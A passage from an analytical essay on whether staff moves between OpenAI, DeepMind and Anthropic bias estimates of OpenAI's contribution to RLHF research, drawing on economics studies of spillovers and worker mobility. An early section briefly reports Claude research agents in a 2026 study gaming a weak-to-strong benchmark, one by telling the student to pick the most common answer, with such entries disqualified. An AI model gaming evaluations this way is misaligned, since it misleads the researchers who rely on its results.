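When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions. Results were much worse when models were trained to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They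 also warned that their setup might have made the tasks too easy to learn, since models learn from text by people who can already do these tasks well.

Five months later, Leike announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic, referring to the name of the OpenAI team he had just left. His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, all of which had been part of his work at OpenAI.

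Researchers soon tried related methods without the teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm in which a model labels a set of examples itself. The algorithm splits the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one, and has it relabel the group left out. It also corrects labels that contradict one another. Over many rounds, this favours labels that help predict the others.

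In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a direct continuation of the OpenAI work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared results in a forum. The main test was again to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their simpler methods reached 0.75 by training the student on only half of the examples, chosen mainly because the teacher's labels fitted patterns the student already had.

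The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on code (0.47). However, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas in training Claude Sonnet 4. The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, which made it easier to find tricks that worked only on these models and datasets. Some agents cheated, including one that ignored the teacher on mathematics problems and told the student to choose the most common answer. The researchers disqualified such entries.

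Two of the five authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also written the 2023 OpenAI paper. Kirchner continued the programme in August 2026 with Chen and Wen, but without Leike as a co-author. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they set Claude agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For the seven kinds that human researchers also tackled, the agents' best method beat every human idea. The comparison was uneven because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

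The weak-to-strong programme belongs in both labs' records. OpenAI paid for the researchers who designed the experiment, the measure and the first methods. Anthropic supplied the agents and paid for the later studies. The two efforts were not independent, because Leike and Kirchner worked on the problem at both labs. Someone who used Anthropic as a control could easily miss this and conclude that a second lab had come to the same problem independently.

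It is less clear how much the move itself mattered. OpenAI had released code for the 2023 experiments, and the Claude agents in 2026 trained small models that anyone could download, so Anthropic could have taken up the problem without hiring anybody from OpenAI. Leike's arrival probably explains why Anthropic gave the problem priority more than why it was able to work on it.

### Irving leaves the labs

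Irving took his interest in debate outside the three labs when he left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He started in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In 2026 he decided to return to the San Francisco area for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Debate is among the methods it plans to study.

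In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he used to think most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, and called that view "a bad take". He now thinks companies' safety work covers a fairly narrow range, which he blames on culture, some groupthink and a tendency to favour work that only companies can do. Resolution, a nonprofit, likewise argues that most safety research at AI labs has narrowed to too few approaches, though it has an interest in saying so because it uses this argument to raise money and recruit. If Irving is right, the labs' research would look alike even if nobody had moved between them. Comparing the labs also could not show what safety researchers might have tried in a world with different labs.

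### Is the movement one-way?

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) analysed hiring data and found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

These ratios cover all engineers, not safety researchers specifically. They also don't show how many people moved, since eight moves against one and 800 against 100 give the same ratio. Differences in lab size may affect them too. If one lab has 1,000 engineers, another has 200, and 2% of each lab's engineers leave for the other, 20 people go one way and four go the other. The ratio is 5 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire's phrase "more likely" suggests that it adjusted for lab size, but it also said the imbalance was partly to be expected because DeepMind has a larger,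 longer-serving team, which would be an odd explanation if the ratios already accounted for size.

The public evidence on safety researchers' moves in 2026 is mostly about individuals. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, described Vallone's move as part of a pattern in which Anthropic kept drawing alignment researchers from OpenAI. But Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that Karpathy, another prominent recruit, would work on the first stage of Claude's training, not on safety.

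OpenAI was also hiring. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned in January 2026 from Thinking Machines, Murati's start-up. Such start-ups may struggle to match the cash pay at larger companies, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's alignment team also includes a former member of AISI's control team, according to MATS, and Christiano was due to join the company's board. But none of these people came from Anthropic. Journalists may pay more attention to people who leave OpenAI, especially if they criticise it as they leave, so the named cases could exaggerate the imbalance. SignalFire's figures also show an imbalance in Anthropic's favour, though, so people who move between the two companies probably do go mainly to Anthropic.

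Anthropic's safety research since 2024 is an even worse control for estimating OpenAI's contribution than its early work on RLHF. Its founders had left OpenAI by early 2021, but Leike, Kirchner and Vallone brought experience from later years there. At DeepMind, Irving's departure removed the clearest personal link to OpenAI's early work on preference learning, but three of Sparrow's four lead authors had gone to OpenAI by 2026. DeepMind might have kept them if OpenAI hadn't existed, so its later record may differ from what it would have achieved without OpenAI.

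## In which direction does staff movement bias the estimate?

Staff movement can bias the estimate in either direction. People who leave OpenAI for another lab help that lab get results sooner, so OpenAI's lead over it looks too small. When OpenAI hires people the other lab would otherwise have employed, it delays that lab's results, so OpenAI's lead looks too large. Both kinds of movement happened before the RLHF papers of 2022. Nobody knows which effect was bigger, but a simple formula shows what someone must assume to treat the observed lead as a minimum or a maximum.

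### The formula

Suppose OpenAI reached a result on date T and the control reached a comparable result on date C. The observed lead is:

G = C − T

This equals OpenAI's contribution only if the control would also have finished on date C in a world without OpenAI. There are two reasons to expect a different date. The control would have lacked the people and ideas that it got from OpenAI, which in reality brought its result forward by s months. But it could also have employed people who in reality worked at OpenAI, and they would have brought its result forward by d months. Without OpenAI, the control would therefore have finished on:

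C′ = C + s − d

If no other lab would have got there sooner, C′ is also the date on which the world would have had the result, which is T′. OpenAI's contribution is then:

T′ − T = (C + s − d) − T = G + s − d

OpenAI's contribution is the observed lead, plus the help that the control got from OpenAI, minus the help that the control missed because OpenAI employed the people who could have given it. The observed lead is correct only if these two amounts of help are equal.

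The formula assumes that the control is the lab that would have been first without OpenAI. Suppose DeepMind would have reached the result 16 months after OpenAI did, and a university group only ten months after. OpenAI's contribution is then ten months. With several candidates, the contribution is the smallest value of G + s − d among them, so a correct calculation for any one lab gives only an upper limit on OpenAI's contribution. The candidates would also have competed for staff. Christiano could not have worked full-time for both DeepMind and a university, so an analyst who gives each of them a large d because of him is counting him twice.

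If the control is the lab that came closest behind OpenAI, it will tend to be the lab that OpenAI helped most, because that help shortens the gap. This rule would select Anthropic over DeepMind, on the grounds that the closest lab looks most likely to have been first without OpenAI.

### Two cases with the same gap

The 208 days between the InstructGPT and Sparrow papers are roughly seven months. The following cases both start from a gap of seven months, but the values of s and d are invented:

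| | Much help, little lost | Little help, much lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's result | March 2022 | March 2022 |
| Control's actual result | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Control's result without help from OpenAI | October 2023 (s = 12) | November 2022 (s = 1) |
| Control's result with OpenAI's staff as well | July 2023 (d = 3) | March 2022 (d = 8) |
| OpenAI's contribution | 7 + 12 − 3 = 16 months | 7 + 1 − 8 = 0 months |

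The observed lead is less than half of OpenAI's contribution when the control lab got a lot of help and lost few people. If the control lab instead got little help and lost many people, OpenAI's whole lead comes from employing researchers who would have produced the result just as soon at the control lab.

If d were nine months instead of eight in the right-hand column, OpenAI's contribution would be −1 month, meaning the result would have come a month sooner without OpenAI. This is plausible because a handful of specialists may well work faster in one team than in two teams that don't share everything.

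### What each kind of move does

| Event | Effect on the formula | The observed lead is... |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI researcher joins the control | raises s | too small |
| The control uses OpenAI's papers or code | raises s | too small |
| A researcher at the control joins OpenAI | raises d | too large |
| OpenAI hires someone who would otherwise have joined the control | raises d | too large |

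A move also changes how fast OpenAI works, but the estimate needs no correction for that. Take the earlier example in which Leike's move brought InstructGPT forward by one month and set Sparrow back by two. Without OpenAI, he would presumably have stayed at DeepMind and Sparrow would have appeared two months sooner, so d is 2 and the seven-month lead shrinks to five. It doesn't shrink to four, because OpenAI did finish a month sooner with his help. Similarly, if losing researchers to Anthropic slowed InstructGPT down, the delay did reduce OpenAI's contribution.

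The timing of a move matters too. Three of Sparrow's lead authors moved to OpenAI, but only after finishing Sparrow, so their departure can't have delayed it.

Much of d does not appear in records of who moved. If a researcher joined OpenAI from a university but would otherwise have gone to DeepMind, DeepMind lost someone who was never on its staff. Help from OpenAI is easier to spot, because former OpenAI employees appear on the control's papers and those papers cite OpenAI's work. Someone who counts moves will therefore find a larger share of s than of d, and will be too quick to conclude that the observed lead understates OpenAI's contribution.

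### Irving, Leike and Anthropic's founders

Irving's move raises s when DeepMind is the control. His experience from OpenAI very likely influenced GopherCite or Sparrow.

But he may also belong in d. Without OpenAI, he could have moved from his theorem-proving work at Google Brain to DeepMind, which Google also owned. Suppose he brought Sparrow forward by six months, and would have brought it forward by four if he had gone to DeepMind without working at OpenAI. He then adds six months to s and four to d, so the correction for him is only two months. If he would have stayed with theorem proving, he adds nothing to d and the correction is the full six months.

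Irving's move probably means the observed lead is too small, but by less than he contributed to DeepMind. The lead could instead be too large if he would otherwise have joined DeepMind in 2017 and done the same work there. This seems less likely because he only began to think about safety in detail with his new colleagues at OpenAI, though some of them might have gone to DeepMind too.

The direction of the bias is clearer for Leike. He left DeepMind for OpenAI, which raises d and makes the observed lead too large. The main doubt is whether he would have left DeepMind anyway if OpenAI hadn't existed.

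His departure probably had a modest effect, since his experiments at DeepMind had been on games. If his move alone explained OpenAI's whole lead, and no help went the other way, Sparrow would have appeared seven months sooner had he stayed. That is a lot to expect from one person on a project with 34 authors, though a team leader can make that much difference by starting a project earlier.

The formula fails for Anthropic's founders, at least when Anthropic is the control, because they did much the same jobs at both companies. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, Brown and Mann helped build the large models and the infrastructure for training them, and McCandlish led the analysis of how performance grows with model size, and advised Henighan and Kaplan. Askell and colleagues describe a similar division of labour at Anthropic a year and a half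 later. Brown and McCandlish led the work on efficient training, Mann worked on the core training infrastructure, Henighan managed the computing cluster, and Kaplan led the project.

If we take these people away from Anthropic, no company is left to reach the result, so s has no finite value. If we then give the people back, d has no finite value either, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The formula works only for a control that would have existed without OpenAI. It can still estimate what OpenAI added after January 2021, because Anthropic's founders had left by then.

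When DeepMind is the control, the same founders raise d instead. None of them went to DeepMind, so they gave it little direct help, but some might have worked there if OpenAI had never hired them. The size of the increase depends on where they would have gone.

Researchers also stayed in touch after changing employer. Ouyang and colleagues thank Mann and Kaplan, who had both already published with Anthropic, for feedback on the InstructGPT paper. Glaese and colleagues thank Deep Ganguli, another author of Anthropic's papers, for comments on a draft of Sparrow. Comments on a nearly finished paper can't have moved its date by much. But people who read each other's drafts presumably talk at other times too, and whatever Anthropic learned from OpenAI in those conversations belongs in s.

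### The same problem in other fields

The requirement that OpenAI not have affected the control is an instance of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) traces this assumption to work by David Cox in 1958 and Donald Rubin in 1980.

The assumption often fails, and there are well-studied examples in each direction. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) evaluated a programme that treated Kenyan schoolchildren for intestinal worms. Treated children spread fewer worms, so untreated children benefited too. A study that compares the two groups will underestimate the drug's effect, just as a comparison with DeepMind underestimates OpenAI's contribution if DeepMind got a lot of help from OpenAI.

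Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, found the reverse in France. They studied a scheme that helped young, educated people find jobs. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly chose who got it. After eight months, those assigned to the scheme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly from taking jobs that would otherwise have gone to job seekers without help. The programme had very little net benefit. This resembles the case in which OpenAI leads only because it has the people DeepMind would have hired.

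Irving's move has a close parallel in medical trials, where contamination occurs when patients in the control group receive the treatment under study. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* examined 234 articles on trials of complex mental-health treatments. Typically, about one in eight control patients received the treatment. A leading cause was that the same clinicians treated both groups and could carry techniques between them. Researchers tried to prevent this by having each clinician give only one kind of treatment, or by separating the groups in place or time. Nobody can impose such rules on AI researchers, especially after the fact.

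*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* found, using data on US firms, that a firm's research gives other firms useful knowledge but also takes business from its rivals. The gain from shared knowledge was much larger than the loss of business, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. This is only mild evidence that s usually exceeds d, because the harm in that study came from lost sales, whereas d comes from lost staff, and because AI safety had far fewer specialists than most industries.

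The formula for OpenAI's contribution is a version of a general result. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, studied a common method that compares how much two groups change after only one of them is treated. They proved that if the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, then:

observed difference = effect on the treated group − effect on the control group

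For the labs, OpenAI brings the control's result forward by s − d months. G therefore equals OpenAI's contribution minus (s − d), so OpenAI's contribution is G + s − d. The assumption that the groups would have changed equally plays the same role as the assumption that the control would have been first.

Mealli and Viviens illustrate the result with David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Average employment per fast-food restaurant then rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in eastern Pennsylvania. From the difference of 2.75, Card and Krueger concluded that the higher wage had increased employment.

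But most of the difference comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If some Pennsylvanians crossed the border for better pay, the law may have reduced employment there, and the comparison would count Pennsylvania's loss as New Jersey's gain. The law may even have reduced employment in both states, but by more in Pennsylvania. OpenAI could likewise have gained part of its lead by drawing staff away from DeepMind.

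### Leaving out affected controls

One remedy is to compare only with units that the treatment didn't reach, but these are often the least similar to the treated ones. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) describes how spillovers may explain two conflicting studies of Empowerment Zones, poor US neighbourhoods where businesses got incentives to set up. One study compared the zones with places that had applied and been turned down, which were typically far away, and found that the programme significantly reduced poverty. The other used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. If the benefits spread over the boundary, the nearest areas would have improved too and hidden the effect. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could hide some of OpenAI's contribution in the same way.

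Leaving out affected controls can also make the estimate worse. In *The inclusive synthetic control method*, Di Stefano and Mellace (2024) re-examined the effect of reunification on West Germany's economy. The usual approach is to build a "synthetic" West Germany, a weighted average of other countries that followed a similar path before reunification. Austria gets the largest weight, 0.42, but reunification may have affected Austria too. Without Austria, the average matches West Germany's earlier path much less well, and the estimated harm is about 42% larger than under the paper's proposed method.

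Their method keeps Austria as a control and corrects for reunification's effect on it. They build a synthetic version of every country that reunification may have affected, which gives one equation for each unknown effect, and then solve the equations together. This requires some countries that reunification didn't affect, a list of those it may have affected, and enough data from before reunification to choose the weights. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) offers a way to find affected controls without such a list, but it also depends on data from before the event.

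That earlier period is very short for preference learning, because OpenAI staff co-wrote the founding paper within 18 months of the company's start. There are too few earlier results to show how closely DeepMind's progress would normally have tracked that of the people at OpenAI.

### Modelling the influence

Another remedy is to measure how strongly the treatment reached each control and estimate what a given amount of exposure does. Statisticians call the rule that assigns these amounts an exposure mapping. Butts gives several examples. In the simplest, a place counts as exposed if any treated place lies within a chosen distance. In another, exposure fades with distance:

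exposure of place i = sum over treated places j of e^(−α × distance from i to j)

A large α means that the influence fades quickly with distance. Butts allows researchers to measure distance by geography or by links in a supply chain or social network. For AI labs, a natural measure would be the number of former OpenAI staff on a project.

A headcount can easily mislead, because it gives Irving, who helped supervise Sparrow, no more weight than anyone else and leaves out OpenAI's published papers. By that measure, DeepMind was hardly exposed to OpenAI's influence when it built Sparrow.

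Even with a good measure of exposure, a researcher would need data from many labs to convert it into an estimate in months. A study of hundreds of towns can show how outcomes vary with exposure. Here there are only two labs to compare, so any difference between DeepMind and Anthropic could be due to exposure or to money, talent, management or luck.

The analyst has to use judgement to rule out some of the ways influence could spread. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) shows that if every unit can affect every other in any way, an experiment provides no useful information about the average effects of different kinds of exposure. Ruling out an influence that was real leaves an error in the estimate. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) shows that the remaining bias in its own method depends on the spillovers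 the analyst overlooked. An estimate that allowed for Irving's move but left out OpenAI's papers would still be wrong by the effect of those papers.

### Why only bounds are left

Mealli and Viviens also consider what researchers can conclude when they know little about how influence spreads. The observed difference is a minimum for the true effect if the control benefited on balance, and a maximum if it suffered on balance. So if DeepMind gained more from OpenAI than it lost, OpenAI brought the result forward by at least seven months, or by at least ten if the net gain was at least three months.

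They also discuss the assumption that the treatment affected the treated group more than the control, whichever way the effects went. If so, the observed difference at least has the right sign. The assumption makes sense for air pollution from a new mine, which should affect people nearby more than people far away, but it is harder to defend for the labs. In the invented case with s = 1 and d = 8, OpenAI set the control back by seven months and contributed nothing to the date of the result. The assumption rules out this possibility, which is the one a sceptic about OpenAI's contribution has in mind.

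Each comparison gives one known number, G, but two unknown ones, s and d. Adding Anthropic as a second control gives another gap, but also another s and d. Crépon and colleagues could separate the benefits of their scheme from the harm because they varied its size across 235 labour markets, whereas OpenAI was founded only once, so there is no similar variation to use.

An analyst can still choose plausible ranges for s and d. For example, if s is between 2 and 12 months and d is between 0 and 8 months (invented figures), a gap of seven months would put OpenAI's contribution between 1 month (7 + 2 − 8) and 19 months (7 + 12 − 0).

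The true uncertainty may be smaller than the ranges of s and d suggest, because both depend on how much experienced people matter. If they matter little, both numbers are near the bottom of their ranges, and OpenAI's contribution is 7 + 2 − 0 = 9 months. If they matter a great deal, both are near the top, and it is 7 + 12 − 8 = 11 months. But the changes in s and d may not reliably cancel. OpenAI's papers helped DeepMind regardless of who worked there, and OpenAI employed many more specialists in preference learning than it lost to DeepMind, so d could grow faster than s.

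The choice of G matters less than it seems. If DeepMind's comparable result is GopherCite instead of Sparrow, the gap falls from seven months to 17 days, and OpenAI's contribution becomes almost exactly s − d. That contribution could still be a year or more, but only if OpenAI's people and papers sped DeepMind up (s) far more than OpenAI's hiring slowed it down (d).

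## Would the same people have done the work without OpenAI?

The same people would probably have done some of the work without OpenAI. Several of the researchers behind preference learning were interested in the problem before OpenAI hired them, and Google or DeepMind would have been glad to employ most of them. A paper like "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) could therefore have appeared anyway, perhaps a year or two later. It is harder to imagine the switch to language models happening elsewhere, because it owed a lot to people who might never have worked together without OpenAI.

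A lab and its researchers can make different contributions to the same result. In a hypothetical case, a team at OpenAI published a result in 2019. The same people would have published it in 2020 in other jobs, and OpenAI would have needed until 2022 with other staff. If nobody else would have published it before 2022, the researchers brought the result forward by three years and OpenAI brought it forward by one. If the team would have published in 2019 wherever its members worked, OpenAI's contribution would be zero. All of OpenAI's lead would then come from d, the help that other labs missed because OpenAI employed these people.

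OpenAI's contribution depends more on whether another employer would have taken its place than on whether someone else would have replaced Christiano, which is what Christiano and Habryka mainly argued about.

### Where they might have worked

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case had already made many of the founders' emails public. The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show how much other labs wanted the same people OpenAI did.

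On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said DeepMind had been cornering people at NIPS, the field's main conference, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

Two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk figures on what rival employers were paying. "John", evidently Schulman (the only John among the staff Musk had congratulated on the launch), had an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind and thought he could easily get $300,000. "Wojciech", presumably the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab. OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 each, plus shares in start-ups. The day after the launch, it raised the salary to $275,000 and asked for a personal promise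 to ignore all counteroffers.

Schulman could have gone to DeepMind for similar money, and without OpenAI he quite possibly would have. He would have brought valuable skills. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with an algorithm that Schulman and others had published in 2015, months before OpenAI began.

These emails are not fully reliable. Altman was passing on a rumour while asking Musk about higher pay, and recruits have an incentive to mention their best offers. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk told the court that Google's founders had repeatedly tried to stop Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, from leaving for OpenAI. His testimony has a similar problem, because he was claiming credit for recruiting Sutskever when he said this. But Brockman's email, written a decade earlier, also mentions the large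 sums Google had offered Sutskever.

Amodei, Christiano and Irving joined OpenAI after its founding, so the best evidence of what they would have done without it comes from their earlier careers. Amodei worked at Google Brain until 2016. That June he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five research problems. One was how to train an agent when people can judge its behaviour only occasionally, and Christiano's team worked on a version of it a year later. Amodei's co-authors included Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley; Olah, also at Google Brain; and Schulman, who had already moved to OpenAI. Most of these researchers were thinking about how to train agents with limited human judgement before OpenAI employed them.

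Christiano had been writing about it since 2015, but it is less clear that he would have run the experiments. His background was in theoretical computer science, and he returned to it when he left OpenAI in 2021. If he had stayed at a university, he might have published a small study with a simulated judge, or more essays. He could also have worked with DeepMind, where Leike would have been a natural partner.

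Leike was at DeepMind anyway, and his interest in using feedback sparingly predates the joint project. In the problem he and his co-authors studied in 2016, an agent sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty, so it has to work out when the information is worth it. Christiano and colleagues faced a similar choice about which clips to show people. They called their own approach crude, cited the 2016 work as an example of a better one, and left that for future research. Leike had not been working on how to turn comparisons into a reward model, so without Christiano he might have reached the 2017 method less directly.

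Irving is the person for whom this question is hardest to answer. He was proving theorems with neural networks at Google Brain and began to think about safety in detail only with his colleagues at OpenAI. Yet the language project probably depended on him more than on anyone else. Christiano had shelved his own prototype in 2017, and he recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that Irving was more convinced than he was that language models were the most important thing to study. If Irving had stayed at Google Brain, he would have had excellent language models nearby, but perhaps no one who could interest him in training them on human judgements.

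Without OpenAI, Google might have employed most of the people who developed preference learning. Amodei and Irving could have been at Google Brain, where Brown also spent some time before returning to OpenAI in 2018. Leike and Legg were at DeepMind, which wanted to hire Schulman. Google owned both groups, although Google Brain was mainly in California and DeepMind was mainly in London.

### What OpenAI supplied

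Having the right people would not have been enough if their employer could not give them what they needed. At least five things helped the work at OpenAI:

| What helped | When OpenAI had it | When Google or DeepMind could have matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's argument for using real human judges | 2017 | 2017, if Amodei and Christiano had still worked together |
| Alec Radford's skill with language models | 2017 | 2017, at Google Brain |
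| GPT-2 | February 2019 | October 2019, when Google published T5 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2021, with Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher |
| Requests from paying customers | mid-2020 | probably 2023, when Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public |

The advice was Amodei's own, so OpenAI deserves credit for it only to the extent that it brought him and Christiano together. They had already written a paper together while working for different institutions. But Amodei managed Christiano at OpenAI, and a manager can change a project's plan more easily than a distant co-author can.

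Radford's help is also easy to overrate. The prototype he built with Christiano did not lead directly to anything, and the transformer, the design behind all the later models, came from researchers at Google, who published it in the summer of 2017. Radford's larger contribution was to the GPT models, which gave the safety researchers something worth training.

Google's T5 had up to 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest GPT-2. Its developers trained it to summarise news articles, one of the tasks Irving's team had used a month earlier, but they had it imitate human summaries rather than asking people which summaries they preferred. By the end of 2019, Google had a suitable model but apparently no team that wanted to use it for preference learning. Amodei and Irving would have been the obvious people to start such a team.

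One objection to this is that T5 came out eight months after GPT-2, so OpenAI's example may have encouraged Google to build it. Another is that a large company doesn't automatically let its safety researchers use its best models. At OpenAI, Irving's team built its training system while colleagues were building GPT-2, and Amodei was senior enough to have a say in both.

GPT-3 was further ahead. Google announced LaMDA a year after it, and DeepMind published Gopher seven months after that. Both labs had seen GPT-3 by then, so they might have taken longer without OpenAI. OpenAI was unusually willing to spend most of its resources on one very large model, and that willingness may be the hardest thing on the list to replace. However, RLHF did not need a model of that size, as OpenAI's summarization work and the smallest InstructGPT model showed. Later experiments, in which AI systems help people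 judge AI outputs, did need something like GPT-3.

The InstructGPT team learned from customers' requests what people wanted from a language model. These requests were useful but not essential, since Anthropic and DeepMind trained their assistants by paying people to talk to them. Google also had billions of search queries, though these show what people want to know much better than what they would ask a chatbot to write.

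OpenAI managed without reinforcement learning for a time. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's index of its models, point out that the company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, used a reward model and reinforcement learning. A lab without Schulman or Christiano could have used the simpler imitation method and got some of the benefit.

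Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas come from top people, and that huge computing clusters were well worth having but less important. Economists have tested similar claims about how much a workplace matters, using much larger groups of workers.

### Following people from job to job

Researchers' moves between labs make comparisons of the labs' results unreliable, but they also make it possible to compare the same person's work at two labs. If a researcher is equally productive at both, the workplace probably matters little. If everyone who moves from one lab to another becomes more productive, the second lab is probably a better place to do research.

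Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, applied this idea to the pay of over a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms. Their model has roughly this form:

log(pay) = person effect + firm effect + other factors + noise

A worker who moves from firm A to firm B keeps the same person effect, so, apart from noise and the other factors, the change in pay equals B's firm effect minus A's. With enough movers, an economist can estimate an effect for every firm the movers link. Abowd and his co-authors found that differences between people mattered more for pay than differences between firms.

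Kline (2024) notes in *Firm Wage Effects* that some earlier conclusions came from an inaccurate calculation. More recent estimates for the United States and Europe typically put the standard deviation of firm effects at about 0.2 on the log scale, which means that a firm one standard deviation above another pays the same worker about 22% more.

In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) applied the same approach to scientists' research output instead of pay. They used 563,620 papers from 15 life-science journals and followed more than 19,000 scientists who changed institution. They measured each scientist's output by counting papers on which the scientist was the first author or one of the last two, with more weight for highly cited papers. They then compared the change in a mover's output with the gap between the average scientist's output at the old and new institutions.

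Chandra and Xu found that differences between institutions explained 50 to 60% of the gap in their scientists' average output. On that estimate, a scientist who moved to an institution with 20% higher average output would produce 10 to 12% more. The increase would be 20% if the institution explained the whole gap, and zero if talent did. *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, a revised version of the paper with nearly 40,000 movers, reports the same range.

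Around two-thirds of the institutional effect came from star researchers, whom the earlier version defines as the top 5% at each institution. If AI labs work the same way, it is hard to separate OpenAI's contribution from that of its staff. Much of what Christiano gained from being at OpenAI would have come from working with Amodei, Irving and Radford, and Irving would have gained in the same way from working with Christiano. A new employer could have provided most of that benefit only by hiring several of them.

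The share may well differ for other kinds of research. Chandra and Xu mention that Lerner and colleagues, who pioneered this design for university scientists, found that universities explained only about a fifth of the variation in commercially relevant work. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) estimates that inventors' own abilities were five to ten times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining how much each inventor produced. The study used 37 years of US patents and, according to NYU Stern, covered over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies.

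This finding is compatible with Chandra and Xu's. They explain the gap between the averages of two institutions, while Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues explain the differences among individual inventors, which are huge even within one firm. Even if some inventors were ten times as productive as their colleagues, moving to a better firm could still raise everyone's output by a tenth. The effect of the move is more relevant to whether Christiano would have done the same work elsewhere.

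It also matters whether people move together. Groysberg and Nanda (2004) followed research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996 in *Can They Take It With Them?* Star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. In the published version, those who moved with teammates or to a more capable firm showed no significant decline, and those who moved to an equally capable firm recovered after two years.

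Anthropic's founders moved as a team, so this evidence suggests they would have lost little by leaving OpenAI in 2021. It is less informative about the years before OpenAI formed the team. In 2016 they were only a few acquaintances at different institutions. OpenAI may have contributed more by bringing them together than by anything it later gave them.

### What a new recruit brings

Researchers who leave can take ideas with them even if they leave behind the conditions that made them productive. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, measured how much firms use the ideas of the inventors they hire. Their method had three steps:

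1. They found patents by inventors who later changed firms, and matched each with a similar patent from the same year and field.
2. They counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in its own patents, before and after the inventor arrived.
3. They compared the change for the recruits' patents with the change for the matched ones.

The third step was necessary because hiring firms had cited the recruits' patents unusually often even before hiring them. Firms tend to recruit people whose work already interests them, so counting only the citations made after a move would overstate its effect.

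After this correction, firms increased their use of a recruit's earlier ideas by about 202%, or 219% in the version Singh and Agrawal (2011) published a year later. The average rose from a low base of 0.014 citations a year for each idea to 0.040. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits citing their own earlier work, and only a third came from people other than the recruits and their collaborators. The recruits' share stayed high for years, so their new colleagues were slow to take up the ideas.

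Irving's move fits this pattern fairly well. DeepMind had already written papers on preference learning with OpenAI before he arrived, so it would be wrong to credit him with every use DeepMind made of OpenAI's methods from 2020 onwards. He also worked on GopherCite and Sparrow himself, much as the typical recruit in the patent data kept building on earlier inventions.

If ideas tend to move with the people who have them, Christiano would probably have pursued his wherever he worked. That makes OpenAI more replaceable as a place to pursue ideas that its researchers already had when they arrived. The same argument doesn't apply to ideas they developed together at OpenAI, including most of Irving's ideas on safety.

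### Too few movers

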